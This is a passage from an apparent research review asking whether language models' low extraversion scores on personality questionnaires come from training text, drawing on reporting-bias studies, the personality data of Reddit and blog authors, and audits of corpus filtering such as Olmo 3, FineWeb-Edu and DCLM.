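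Some evidence suggests that extraverts' tendency to use more words in conversation doesn't carry over to writing. Mehl, Robbins and Holleran (2012), in *How Taking a Word for a Word Can Be Problematic*, compared the recorded conversations of 90 students, nearly all of those in the 2006 study, with private essays in which the same students typed whatever came to mind for 20 minutes. Extraverts produced more words in conversation but not in the essays. Since everyone had to write for the same 20 minutes, the result is only weak evidence of how much extraverts write when nobody asks them to.

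The link between personality and style also differed between the two settings. Mehl, Robbins and Holleran measured "verbal immediacy", a personal, involved style with many present-tense verbs and uses of "I" and few long words. It was a sign of extraversion in conversation but of neuroticism in the private essays. A model that saw mostly private-sounding writing could therefore learn to associate a lively, personal style with anxious people. This effect would be subtler than a shortage of social content, and nobody appears to have tested it in language models.

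### Reporting bias and social routine

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) showed how poorly word counts can reflect reality. It concerned programs that learned facts by counting how often text stated them. One such program extracted nearly a million statements that people can have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 that they can have a spleen. Gordon and Van Durme also looked up common actions in a dataset of phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006.

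| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
| blinked | 390,692 |
| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

Murder comes up nearly five times as often as hugging, and lateness 15 times as often as punctuality. Gordon and Van Durme also compared mentions of travel accidents with official statistics. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, but plane crashes came up more than twice as often in the web text. That is fewer than 3 mentions per motorcycle crash and more than 7,000 per plane crash, though the true ratio is less extreme because the text also covered other years and countries.

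They give two main reasons for the mismatch. People leave out what their readers already know or can work out, so they rarely write "the man with two legs". People also write about what interests them, and mention things they value even when those things aren't surprising. For example, a report on a forest fire lists the homes destroyed but not the chipmunks killed.

For both reasons, people probably write about a party more readily than an ordinary chat. A few words with a cashier are expected and matter little to anyone, while a party breaks the routine and involves people the writer cares about. Small talk made up about 16 per cent of talking time in Tackman and colleagues' recordings, and it probably accounts for much less of what people write about their conversations.

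However, the same reasons apply to time spent alone, perhaps more strongly. Few people write about brushing their teeth or spending an evening on the sofa. People breathe and blink thousands of times a day and hug far less often, yet hugging appears in the web text almost as often as breathing and more often than blinking. The two most frequent actions in the table, speaking and laughing, are usually social. These counts suggest that social life is not underrepresented in the text, though only weakly, because Gordon and Van Durme picked the words as illustrations and "spoke" also covers speeches and press conferences.

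A simple formula makes clear what the corpus explanation needs. Let *p* be the share of their time that people spend in company, and let *r* be the amount they write about an hour in company divided by the amount they write about an hour alone. The share of writing about daily life that describes company is then

*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*).

Tackman and colleagues' participants were alone 57 per cent of the time, so *p*, the share of time spent in company, is about 0.43. If people wrote as much about an hour in company as about an hour alone (*r* = 1), 43 per cent of the text would describe time in company. If they wrote twice as much about an hour in company (*r* = 2), the share would be 60 per cent, and if they wrote half as much (*r* = 0.5), it would be 27 per cent. The corpus explanation can be right only if *r* is below 1, and no published study appears to have measured *r*.

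Extraversion questionnaires also ask about the kinds of sociability that people tend to write about. "Am the life of the party" and "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" both concern social events rather than small talk. If missing small talk affected the score, it should affect items about being talkative most and items about parties least. A study that reported models' answers to each item could check this.

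### Learning what people leave unsaid

Facts that people rarely state may still be easy to learn from text. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "Both my legs hurt" implies that they have two legs. Similarly, "I haven't spoken to anyone all week" implies that most people speak to someone more often than that. A program that only counts statements would miss this, but a language model can learn from such clues because it has to predict words from their context.

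Results from social reasoning tests suggest that models pick up a good deal of unstated social knowledge. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?* (2022), Sap and colleagues tested GPT-3 on questions about people's motives, reactions and beliefs. It got 55 per cent right on one test and 60 per cent on another, well below human scores. They partly blamed training on static text, which leaves much of the social context unstated. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, though it struggled to recognise faux pas. GPT-4 had also learned largely from static text, so such text was less of a barrier than it had seemed, although post-training may have contributed to the improvement.

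These results make it harder to argue that models score low because they never learned how social life works, although understanding company is different from seeking it. Models may still score low because they underestimate how common social life is.

### Fiction, letters and forums

Much published writing is almost entirely about people dealing with one another. A novel may cover ten years and skip nearly every evening the heroine spent alone, because the plot advances when characters meet. Film scripts and subtitles are even more weighted toward social interaction, since a screenwriter has to convey most of what matters through dialogue. Someone who knew human life only from novels and films would probably overestimate how often people attend balls, confess their love or argue over dinner. In such texts, reporting bias would make people look more sociable than they are.

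Gordon and Van Durme support the general principle behind this argument, though they didn't measure it for social events. They expect reporting bias to vary by genre and to differ considerably between an encyclopedia and fiction, just as sports pages over-report sport. Anthis and colleagues extend their concern about internet text to published books, but books can over-represent social activity as easily as under-represent it.

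Fiction could also teach a model what extraverts are like without any recordings of real ones. Mehl, Gosling and Pennebaker found that people's beliefs about how personality shows in daily life generally matched the recorded behaviour, especially for extraversion. Novelists who share these beliefs should be able to write convincing extraverts. Consistent with this, Bai and colleagues found that characters from published fiction came closer to the human pattern of extraversion than the characters DeepSeek-V3 invented from census data.

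Fiction writers cut most of the greetings, repetition and idle remarks that fill real conversation, so their dialogue doesn't make up for the small talk missing from other text. Novels also devote many pages to private thought, which may make a solitary, reflective voice seem more common than it is.

Letters and forum posts are closer to ordinary life, but people have particular reasons for writing them. They write letters to friends they can't see in person, often with news of the people they have seen. On forums, they often ask for advice when something has gone wrong, such as when a friend didn't invite them to a party. Just as people write about lateness more than punctuality, they probably describe awkward gatherings more than pleasant ones in such posts. A model could learn from these posts that people socialize often but don't much enjoy it, which would lower its sociability even though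 the text described many social occasions. In other kinds of writing, people prefer to report success. Gordon and Van Durme found "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most people who enter a race lose it. Holiday posts and wedding speeches may well show the same preference.

### The likely direction of the bias

The evidence suggests that people under-report routine contact, such as small talk and brief exchanges with strangers, and over-report memorable social events. The over-reporting probably matters more for extraversion scores, because the questionnaires ask so much about parties and social occasions. If so, what people choose to write about should raise models' scores slightly or leave them unchanged, whereas the corpus explanation requires it to lower them. This conclusion is tentative because nobody has compared how often people mention company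 and solitude with the time they spend in each, and because the balance between the two biases also depends on how much fiction and forum text a corpus contains.

The corpus explanation could still hold in a narrower form, in which training text contains too little idle talk for models to reproduce it well. That would make them poor at casual conversation without making them answer like introverts. To explain low scores, the explanation has to rely more on who writes the text. Far fewer people write at length in public than speak, and if those who do are quieter than average, even a corpus with many accounts of parties would describe them mainly from a quiet person's point of view.

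## The personalities of people who write online

If people write readily about parties and other social events, the corpus explanation depends more on its second claim, that the people who write most of the text are less extraverted than average. The best evidence for this comes from Reddit, where users who posted their personality test results were noticeably introverted, but they may not be typical of the site. Studies of bloggers and Facebook users found little sign of a similar tendency. Extraversion is also only weakly related to how people write, so even a clear shortage of extraverted writers would have a fairly small effect on the text.

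### Reddit users who posted their test results

*PANDORA Talks* (Gjurković, Karan and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset of 17.6 million comments by 10,288 users of Reddit, an anonymous discussion forum, with labels based on what the users said about themselves. For 1,608 users, the researchers found Big Five results in the comments, mostly from online tests. They converted each score to a percentile, the share of a comparison group that scores lower. The average extraversion percentile was 37.4, compared with 50 for a typical group. Another table in the paper, covering 1,652 users, gives 37.1.

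Percentiles can't be compared directly with the gaps in SDs reported for language models, but a rough conversion is possible. The average percentile is the chance that a random Reddit user from the sample outscores a random member of the comparison group. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, then

average percentile / 100 = Φ(*d* / √2),

where *d* is the gap between the two averages in SDs and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An average percentile of 37 gives a *d* of about −0.46, so these users were a little under half an SD less extraverted than the comparison group. That is much less than the 1.28 SDs by which GPT-4o's simulated Spanish students fell short of real ones. It is also much more than the gap for GPT-4o or GPT-5 with no character to play, which was under 0.1 SDs on the Big Five Inventory.

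A larger group of about 9,050 users had posted a Myers-Briggs type, and 79 per cent of them were introverts. The Myers-Briggs test sorts people into 16 types using four either-or categories, one of which is introverted or extraverted. Most personality psychologists reject it, partly because it puts people who score near the middle into one category or the other. Still, among the 393 users with both Myers-Briggs and Big Five results, being an "introvert" on Myers-Briggs correlated −0.75 with Big Five extraversion, so the label does reflect extraversion to some degree. Jayakumar and colleagues also trained their classifier on comments from the larger group (7,134 introverts and 1,920 extraverts).

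The paper's counts for the 16 types add up to 9,548, which is 500 more than its stated total of 9,048. The error is almost certainly in the count for INTP (introverted, intuitive, thinking, perceiving), which appears as 2,833. Changing it to 2,333 corrects the total and gives 7,130 introverts and 1,918 extraverts, close to the separate counts above. It also brings the numbers of intuitive, thinking and perceiving users to within four of the paper's other figures. The correction doesn't affect the overall finding, but it lowers the share of the four most common types, all introverted, from the reported 75 per cent to about 70.

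### How the users were selected

Most people never post their personality type on the internet, and those who do may be unusual. Gjurković (2025) explains in *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* that the Myers-Briggs labels came mainly from "flairs", short tags that users display beside their names, in subreddits such as r/MBTI and r/ENFP. If introverts are keener than extraverts to analyse themselves in such forums, the sample would be introverted even if Reddit as a whole were not. Gjurković and colleagues acknowledge that the users in their sample may not represent Reddit, and say these users certainly don't represent the general population.

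Comparing the two groups suggests that the Myers-Briggs forums attracted introverts. If the Myers-Briggs dividing line splits the general population in half, a group with 79 per cent introverts would be about 0.8 SDs less extraverted than average. That is nearly twice the gap in the Big Five results, which came from comments about particular tests instead of tags in Myers-Briggs forums. The difference could also arise because the dividing line doesn't split the population evenly. The Big Five group was self-selected too, since its members had taken a personality test and chosen to publish the result.

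The comparison groups may have had the opposite effect. The most common test in the dataset came from the company Truity, which gave the researchers the distribution of scores among its test-takers. A percentile of 37 on that test is therefore relative to other people who take personality tests online. If those test-takers are more introverted than the general population, the figure understates how introverted the Reddit users were.

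Gender explains little of the gap. Gjurković cites a 2024 survey in which 61 per cent of Reddit users were men, but the average extraversion percentiles in the dataset were similar, at 37.6 for men and 39.7 for women. Even an all-female sample with these scores would have averaged well below 50.

The Reddit data therefore moderately support the claim about writers, but only for one site. They also suggest that the models in Sotto Porat and Rabinovich's study, which sounded about as extraverted as real Reddit users, were matching an introverted group.

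### Wikipedia editors and bloggers

Wikipedia is a standard part of training corpora, but research on its editors provides little evidence about their extraversion. Social Media Today describes a study by Israeli psychologists, led by Yair Amichai-Hamburger, that gave the Big Five Inventory to 69 Wikipedia contributors and 70 other people. The contributors scored lower on agreeableness. Women averaged 3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.85 for female non-contributors, and men averaged 3.42, compared with 3.58. With groups of this size, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference in extraversion only if it is about half a standard deviation or more.

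*Personality traits and knowledge sharing in online communities*, a study of 256 active Wikipedia users, linked writing articles with trendsetting and a prosocial outlook. Neither trait measures extraversion, though trendsetting does not suggest shyness. Editors' extraversion may not matter much in any case, because an encyclopedia's rules and impersonal style leave little room for it to show in the articles.

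Openness is the trait that most consistently distinguishes bloggers from other people. *Who Blogs?* (Guadagno, Okdie and Eno, 2008) found that people high in openness and neuroticism were more likely to blog, according to the summary quoted in The Dish's *Open-Minded Neurotics* (2009). The link with neuroticism held for women. The summary does not mention extraversion, although The Dish quoted it in a discussion of introverts and blogging. Guy's *What Kind of a Person Blogs?* (2008) gives the sample as 300 students, about 20 per cent of whom blogged. The British Psychological Society reports the researchers' warning that the results may apply only to American college students. *What About Blog?*, a thesis comparing 231 bloggers with 248 non-bloggers, also found that the bloggers were more open to experience.

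Openness is easy to mistake for introversion because both suggest a bookish person. Gjurković and colleagues tested which traits predicted how often 430 Reddit users wrote about philosophical topics. Openness did, but extraversion had almost no effect once age, gender and the other traits were taken into account. A corpus full of abstract discussion may therefore have authors who are unusually open but not unusually introverted.

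### Facebook and Weibo

The largest study of personality and online writing is *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), which analysed 15.4 million Facebook status updates from about 75,000 volunteers who had taken a Big Five test through an app. The volunteers' extraversion averaged −0.07 (SD 1.01) on a standardised scale. The researchers call the distribution of scores typical, and it shows no sign of a large shortage of extraverts. But the average counts each person once, however much they wrote, so it doesn't show whether frequent posters were more or less extraverted than occasional ones. The sample also excluded anyone who had written fewer than 1,000 words.

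*Extroverts Tweet Differently from Introverts in Weibo* (2017) tested 293 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that most scored near the group's average. It classed users as extraverts or introverts if they scored more than half a standard deviation above or below that average. These labels are useful for comparing users with one another, but they would look much the same if every user were quiet. Without a group of non-users, the study can't show whether Weibo attracts extraverts.

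The Reddit and Facebook results fit the idea that platforms with more extraverted users contribute less to training text. Facebook's users looked about average in extraversion, and the researchers obtained their updates from volunteers. Reddit's users looked introverted, and until 2023 anyone could search and download their comments through the Pushshift service. But this compares only two platforms, using self-selected samples and different reference groups. Blogs fit the pattern less well, since many are public and the studies of bloggers do not identify introversion as their distinguishing trait.

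### How extraversion shows in words

Schwartz and colleagues looked for words and phrases that people at one end of each trait used more often, after adjusting for age and gender. Extraverts more often wrote "party", "love you", "boys" and "ladies". Introverts more often wrote "computer", "Internet" and "reading". They also showed a particular interest in Japanese media, using words such as "anime" and "manga".

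Schwartz and colleagues compared their results with an earlier study of 694 blogs, which found similar differences. Extraverted bloggers more often used "bar" (a correlation of 0.23), "drinks" (0.21), "restaurant" (0.21) and "dancing" (0.20), and less often used "cats" (−0.20) and "computer" (−0.19). These were among the strongest results from more than 5,000 words, so chance probably exaggerates them somewhat. Even at 0.23, extraversion accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in how often bloggers write "bar".

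Bloggers' style, like their subject matter, varies with extraversion. *What Are They Blogging About?* found that highly extraverted bloggers documented their lives, addressed the reader directly and vented positive and negative emotions. Unlike a blogger, a chatbot has to address its reader directly.

The blog study also measured narrower facets of extraversion. Gregariousness, the enjoyment of company, correlated with 30 of 66 word categories, most strongly with words about friends (0.26). Assertiveness correlated with only six, none more strongly than 0.14. An author's sociability therefore seems to show more in their writing than their assertiveness does. A corpus with too few extraverted authors should be missing more of the language of sociability than of assertiveness.

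The average correlations across studies are even smaller. *A Meta-analysis of Linguistic Markers of Extraversion* combined 37 results covering 82,132 people and found a correlation of 0.069 between extraversion and positive-emotion words. Extraversion thus accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the variation in how often people use these words.

Combining thousands of weak clues predicts extraversion better than using one alone. Schwartz and colleagues combined all of Facebook users' words, phrases and topics to predict their extraversion, with a correlation of 0.38. Gjurković and colleagues reached 0.39 on Reddit with a model that also used predicted Myers-Briggs types. Both results leave about 85 per cent of the variation in extraversion unexplained.

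Artificial examples can make the differences between extraverts' and introverts' writing look larger than they usually are. *PsychAdapter* describes a way to make a language model write like someone with chosen trait scores. A model trained on tweets and set to extremely high extraversion wrote about parties, getting drunk and a beloved boyfriend. Few real extraverts are that extreme, and much of what they write is about everyday things such as work, football or a broken phone.

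### How much of the imbalance reaches the text

Weak correlations limit how much an unusual group of authors can change a corpus. Suppose that a feature of writing has a correlation *r* with extraversion, and that the authors' average extraversion differs from the population's by *d* SDs. If the relationship is linear, and the authors are typical in other respects, the feature's average differs by

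*r* × *d* SDs.

For the Reddit sample, *d* is about −0.46. Positive-emotion words, which correlate with extraversion at *r* = 0.069, would be only about 0.03 SDs less common than in text by average people. Even the best combination of clues on Facebook, with *r* = 0.38, would differ by only about 0.17 SDs. A model that imitated this text perfectly would sound slightly less extraverted than one trained on text by average people, but few readers would notice.

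A large corpus makes this difference easier to learn, though not bigger. A single author's use of "party" depends on many things besides personality, and these mostly average out over millions of authors. A model could therefore learn a small but consistent difference quite accurately, and a sensitive test might detect it.

The strongest objection to this calculation is that authors also describe themselves. The sentence "I'm an introvert, so I left early" is far better evidence of its author's personality than the word "computer" is. Reddit's personality forums contain many such statements, mostly from introverts, judging by the dataset. Since questionnaire items are also self-descriptions, the formula may underestimate the effect on questionnaire scores, even if it is about right for a model's ordinary prose. This could be tested by removing authors' statements about their own personality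 from a corpus, training a model on the rest and comparing its scores with those of a model trained on the full corpus.

Two other Big Five traits, agreeableness and conscientiousness, suggest that models don't simply inherit the personalities of the people who wrote their training text. The Reddit users averaged the 42nd percentile for agreeableness and the 40th for conscientiousness, and Wikipedia contributors were also less agreeable than other people. Yet GPT-5 scored well above people on both traits. Later training could have raised these two traits while leaving extraversion low, but the corpus explanation would then have to include a reason for the difference.

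### Words per author

A language model learns from text, so people who write more have more influence on it. For example, if a forum had 90 sociable members who wrote 100 words each and 10 quiet members who wrote 5,000 words each, the quiet members would have written 85 per cent of the text. Adding another 90 sociable members who also wrote 100 words each would only reduce that share to 74 per cent.

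The average amount of text per author varies greatly between studies:

| Text | Authors | Average words per author | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook updates (Schwartz and colleagues) | about 75,000 | 4,129 | 34 months |
| Comments by Reddit users with Myers-Briggs types (Gjurković) | 13,631 | about 42,800 | 35 months |
| Blogs in the earlier study | 694 | 115,423 | 24 months on average |

In these samples, one Reddit user wrote as much text as ten Facebook users, and one blogger wrote as much as 28 Facebook users. The samples don't represent their platforms, but they show how a fairly small group of dedicated writers could produce more text than a much larger group who post occasionally.

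The average extraversion of a corpus, counted word by word and measured in SDs from the population average, is

*d* + *r* × (*S* / *W*).

Here *d* is the average for the corpus's authors, counting each once, *r* is the correlation between extraversion and the number of words written, and *W* and *S* are the average and SD of words per author. (For simplicity, the formula assumes that authors' extraversion varies as much as the population's.) In Tidwell and colleagues' recordings of speech, *S* was about 0.7 times *W*, because nearly everyone talks a fair amount. The ratio could be much higher online, where some people write constantly and many write almost nothing. If it were 3, a correlation of −0.1 would lower the corpus average by 0.3 SDs, about two-thirds of the gap in the Reddit sample, and a correlation of +0.1 would raise it by the same amount.

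The sign of *r* is therefore crucial, and either sign is plausible. Extraverts talk more and may post more about their lives, while introverts may prefer long written discussions to conversation. Nobody appears to have published the correlation for a large training corpus. The Reddit dataset contains comments and extraversion scores for about 1,600 people, which is enough for a first estimate.

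## What collection and filtering do to social text

Developers discard most of the text they collect, so even if people write plenty about social life, little of it might reach a model. The third claim of the corpus explanation is only that collection and filtering don't correct a shortage of sociable text, but they could also create one. In open corpora, whose developers document each step, these processes have no consistent effect on social text. Some filters remove nearly all text about friends and family, while others increase the share of conversation. No published audit appears to have compared what happens to sociable and solitary writing, which is the comparison that matters for extraversion.

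### Crawling, cleaning and removing duplicates

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives document counts for most steps. The web text comes from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, an organisation that copies public web pages for anyone to download. Crawlers can't read private messages or most pages that require a login, so the corpus lacks group chats and posts shared only with friends, and later steps can't restore them. These are probably among the most sociable things people write.

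The developers then apply simple rules. For Olmo 3, they discarded pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, pages that were very short, very long or repetitive, and pages that weren't in English. This cut the collection from 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, a loss of about 85 per cent. A minimum-length rule removes a two-line greeting on a page of its own, but a long comment thread can pass because it counts as one document.

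In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) took 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. The rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model removed 28.3 per cent of organisations' pages and 25.9 per cent of individuals' pages, although such rules might be expected to favour companies' polished pages. This was partly because the organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. The same rules removed 19 per cent of the pages in a group of sites that often used the word "blog" and 47 per cent in a group about women's fashion.

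Language filters also tend to keep personal writing. Lucy and colleagues examined what would remain if developers kept only the tenth of pages that fastText, a common language classifier, scored as most like English. That tenth included 22 per cent of the blog pages and 29 per cent of the pages by people who called themselves "mummy". Real filters are much less strict, and the ranking suggests that they remove little chatty English prose.

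Removing duplicates cut the number of web pages in the Olmo 3 data by another 75 per cent, to 9.7 billion. Most of the removed pages were exact copies. The developers also removed near-copies and long passages that recurred across pages, keeping at least one copy of each passage. Websites copy product descriptions and press releases more often than they copy someone's account of a birthday party, so this step probably raises the share of personal writing. The paper doesn't report how the mix of text types changed.

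### What the cleaned web contains

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of similarly cleaned web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels. Where the large model was confident, the classifiers matched its topic label on 93.5 per cent of pages and its format label on 91.8 per cent.

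The topic "Social Life", which covers family, friends, relationships and community, made up 4.8 per cent of the text. That understates how much of the web is about spending time with other people, because each page gets only one topic. Nightlife counts as entertainment, restaurants as food and a five-a-side match as sport. Personal blogs were the largest format, at 22.9 per cent, while comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3 per cent and transcripts of speech 2.5 per cent.

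Linguists divide text into registers, varieties of language suited to particular situations. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) used register labels for an English web corpus from which developers had removed duplicates but little else. Its nine main registers contained about 2.85 trillion tokens. Interactive discussion, mainly forums, made up 314 billion (11 per cent) and spoken language 32 billion (1 per cent). The spoken language comes from material such as interviews and speeches, so it includes little casual conversation. Narrative text made up 545 billion tokens, but most of it was news.

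*Beyond the English Web* (2021) reports that interactive discussion made up about 4 to 8 per cent of each collection of web pages that people had labelled by hand. The categories differ between studies, but all of them suggest that written conversation is roughly a tenth of the web or somewhat less. Conversation makes up a far larger share of human language use, since people talk for hours a day, but the web still gives a model hundreds of billions of tokens of people replying to one another.

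### Quality classifiers

After cleaning, many developers use a classifier to select "high-quality" text. OpenAI trained GPT-3's classifier to tell random web pages apart from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from popular Reddit posts. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Each document's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the document is high quality.

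The researchers then used 10,000 opinion pieces to estimate how features of the text affected the score. Pieces with words such as "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower than similar pieces without them. Compared with pieces about food and restaurants, those about Christmas, dresses and holidays scored about 6 points lower, those about sport, which is often social, scored 25 points higher, and those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher. The classifier gave higher scores to text that resembled news and reference works, and did not penalize social subjects in general.

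Similar differences appeared in 12,100 essays from an English-language exam. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to bring out personal experiences. Prize-winning plays, which are mostly dialogue, also scored lower than novels and nonfiction. If a developer filtered text strictly with such a classifier, the remaining text would contain less of the personal, conversational style linked to extraversion in speech.

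Lucy and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated removing the lowest-scoring tenth of pages. A classifier trained to favour Wikipedia removed 21 per cent of wedding planners' pages, 20 per cent of pages by people who called themselves "momma" and 15 per cent of pages from sites about events. One trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, like the classifier for Meta's first LLaMA model, removed 21 per cent of blog pages. But wedding planners' websites are mostly advertising, so filtering them out removes few accounts of weddings from the training text. Every classifier also kept a larger share of individuals' pages than of organisations' pages, although the Wikipedia-citation classifier did the reverse when the researchers compared sites on the same topic.

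Newer classifiers differ more from one another than from the old ones. FineWeb-Edu imitates a large language model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext selects text that resembles a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Wettig and colleagues used each classifier to select about 30 billion tokens from their 200 billion and compared the results. The table shows each category's share of the text in per cent. Every page has both a topic and a format, so the two sets of categories overlap.

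| Category | Before the classifier | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Life (topic) | 4.8 | 1.3 | 4.4 |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |
| Science and technology (topic) | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Transcripts of speech | 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
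| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

These shares hide how much text disappears. Both classifiers kept about 15 per cent of the tokens overall, so the proportion of a category that survived is

0.15 × (share after) / (share before).

FineWeb-Edu kept about 4 per cent of the text on social life, including friends and family, and 54 per cent of the academic writing. DCLM-fasttext kept 14 per cent of the text on social life, nearly the rate at which it kept text overall, and 22 per cent of the comments and forum posts. A developer who switched from FineWeb-Edu to DCLM-fasttext would nearly triple the share of comments and forum posts in the training text and more than triple the share of text on social life.

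The forum posts that DCLM-fasttext keeps may not be the chattiest ones. Wettig and colleagues tried to reproduce each classifier's benefits by copying only its mixture of topics and formats and choosing pages at random within each category. This recovered 84 per cent of FineWeb-Edu's average gain on benchmarks but only 35 per cent of DCLM-fasttext's, so DCLM-fasttext's gain seems to depend heavily on which pages it selects within each category. Because it selects text that resembles a chatbot's conversations, it may well keep patient explanations more often than banter.

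None of these audits shows whether filtering makes the remaining text less extraverted. A classifier that rejects personal writing discards the diaries of both recluses and socialites. If it removes both at the same rate, the corpus contains less personal writing, but the balance between company and solitude in what remains doesn't change. The corpus explanation would gain support if classifiers rejected accounts of parties more often than accounts of evenings alone. The low scores for holiday articles are slight evidence of this, but Gururangan and colleagues compared them with articles about food, not solitude.

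### The final mix

After filtering web text, developers decide how much of each kind to use and what to add. For *Olmo 3*, they divided each of the 24 topics into 20 quality bands, discarded the worst pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The topic mix could shrink social life's overall share of the text, but the quality classifier could not, because developers ranked pages only against others on the same topic.

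They chose that mix by training many small models on different mixtures, then predicting which mixture would do best on a set of benchmarks. The resulting mix gave much more weight to science, mathematics and software, and less to other topics. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, the share of text about social life depended heavily on the benchmark. A mixture chosen to do well on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, cut that share from 4.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent. One chosen for HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, raised it to 6.1 per cent, and one chosen for both tests raised it to 5.1 per cent.

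Average benchmark scores can also give developers a reason to cut conversation from training text, even if nobody intends to make the corpus less sociable. Myntti and colleagues trained small models on different registers and found that adding forum discussion and speech to their better mixtures noticeably lowered the average score. Most of their nine benchmarks test knowledge or physical and everyday reasoning. A model trained on narrative text did well on the one about social situations.

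The main Olmo 3 training mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages supply 76.1 per cent of it, academic documents 13.6 per cent, code 6.9 per cent and mathematical web pages 2.6 per cent. Research papers and encyclopedic text make up the rest. The mix has no separate source of forum posts, dialogue or subtitles, so any such text comes from the web crawl.

Earlier open corpora included separate sources of conversation. According to *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), the Pile had film and television subtitles, YouTube captions, chat logs from Ubuntu operating system users, and emails from the energy company Enron. *OLMo* (2024) reports that the Dolma corpus had 80 billion tokens from Reddit and 2,180 billion from Common Crawl. The later pretraining mix for OLMo 2, described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), has no separate Reddit source and is over 95 per cent web data. *FlexOlmo* (2025) notes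 that people can no longer freely download the same Reddit data because the site changed its policy in 2023. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which collects only openly licensed and public-domain text, still includes the Ubuntu chats, but these are largely requests for technical help.

Dropping Reddit from the training text could raise or lower a model's extraversion score. It removes a large source of informal conversation, but it may also remove an introverted group of authors, since the Reddit users whose personality scores are known were noticeably introverted.

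Reddit text returns in Olmo 3 in a different form. After the main training, the developers trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to improve particular skills. Of these, 5.9 per cent came from posts in academic subreddits that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as multiple-choice questions. This rewriting can keep the facts in a discussion, but it probably removes the greetings, jokes and disagreements. About 58 per cent of the tokens at this stage came from datasets that the developers label as synthetic, mostly mathematics, code and question answering. The stage used less than 2 per cent as many tokens as the main one, but it comes later and may have more influence than its size suggests.

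### Commercial corpora

Most studies of models' extraversion test commercial models, whose corpora are largely secret. *OLMo* says that developers often don't release training data even for open models, and Lucy and colleagues say that the documentation of prominent commercial models lacks the detail needed for audits like theirs. Outsiders can't tell which quality classifier a company uses, and the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext results show that this choice alone can raise or lower the share of social text several-fold.

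Companies may also have data that open projects lack. They could license forum archives that are no longer free to download, or add real speech by transcribing podcasts and videos. They would need to transcribe a vast amount for it to matter much. At 150 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, an hour of continuous speech yields 12,000 tokens, so 1 per cent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's main mix would take about 5 million hours. Some recorded speech is also lectures and news broadcasts rather than sociable talk.

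Synthetic data adds another uncertainty. When a model rewrites web pages or writes dialogues, the text takes on some of that model's style, which in recent assistants is agreeable and about average in extraversion. If much of a commercial corpus is synthetic, how extraverted its text sounds depends partly on earlier models and less on who writes online. Results from open corpora therefore show how common methods change social text, but they don't show what GPT-4o or GPT-5 was trained on.

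### Scoring a corpus for personality

Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, tried to measure the personality of training text directly. They used a zero-shot classifier, a general-purpose model that sorts text into categories it has had no specific training on. For each passage, it judged how well the text supported two statements, "This response is characterized by extraversion" and the same sentence with "introversion". If *p* is the resulting probability of extraversion, the score is

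1 + 4*p*,

which runs from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. They scored the other traits in the same way and split long documents into sentences or short paragraphs, because the classifier gave most long passages a score near 3.

They applied this to text from four datasets. They scored 10 per cent of BookCorpus, a collection of 11,038 free novels and other books by unpublished authors. They also scored 2 per cent of English Wikipedia, all of WikiText-103 (a selection of good Wikipedia articles) and 20 per cent of the WebText test set. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and held back the test set from training.

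Scores for all traits tended to be above 3. Extraversion and agreeableness were the two most prominent traits in BookCorpus, Wikipedia and the WebText test set, and extraversion was the most prominent in WikiText-103. Taken at face value, this counts against the corpus explanation, since amateur books and popular web pages are quite different kinds of training text, yet both look more extraverted than introverted. The BookCorpus result also fits the idea that fiction overrepresents social life.

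Karra and colleagues next compared GPT-2 with the WebText test set using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores would have to shift to match another. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, the distance for extraversion was 0.048, so its text scored almost the same as its training data. When it continued statements from a 50-item Big Five questionnaire, the distance rose to 0.630, the largest of any trait. Its median extraversion score on these continuations was 3.07, the lowest of the six models they tested. The others ranged from 3.43 for Transformer-XL to 4.06 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one post-trained as an assistant.

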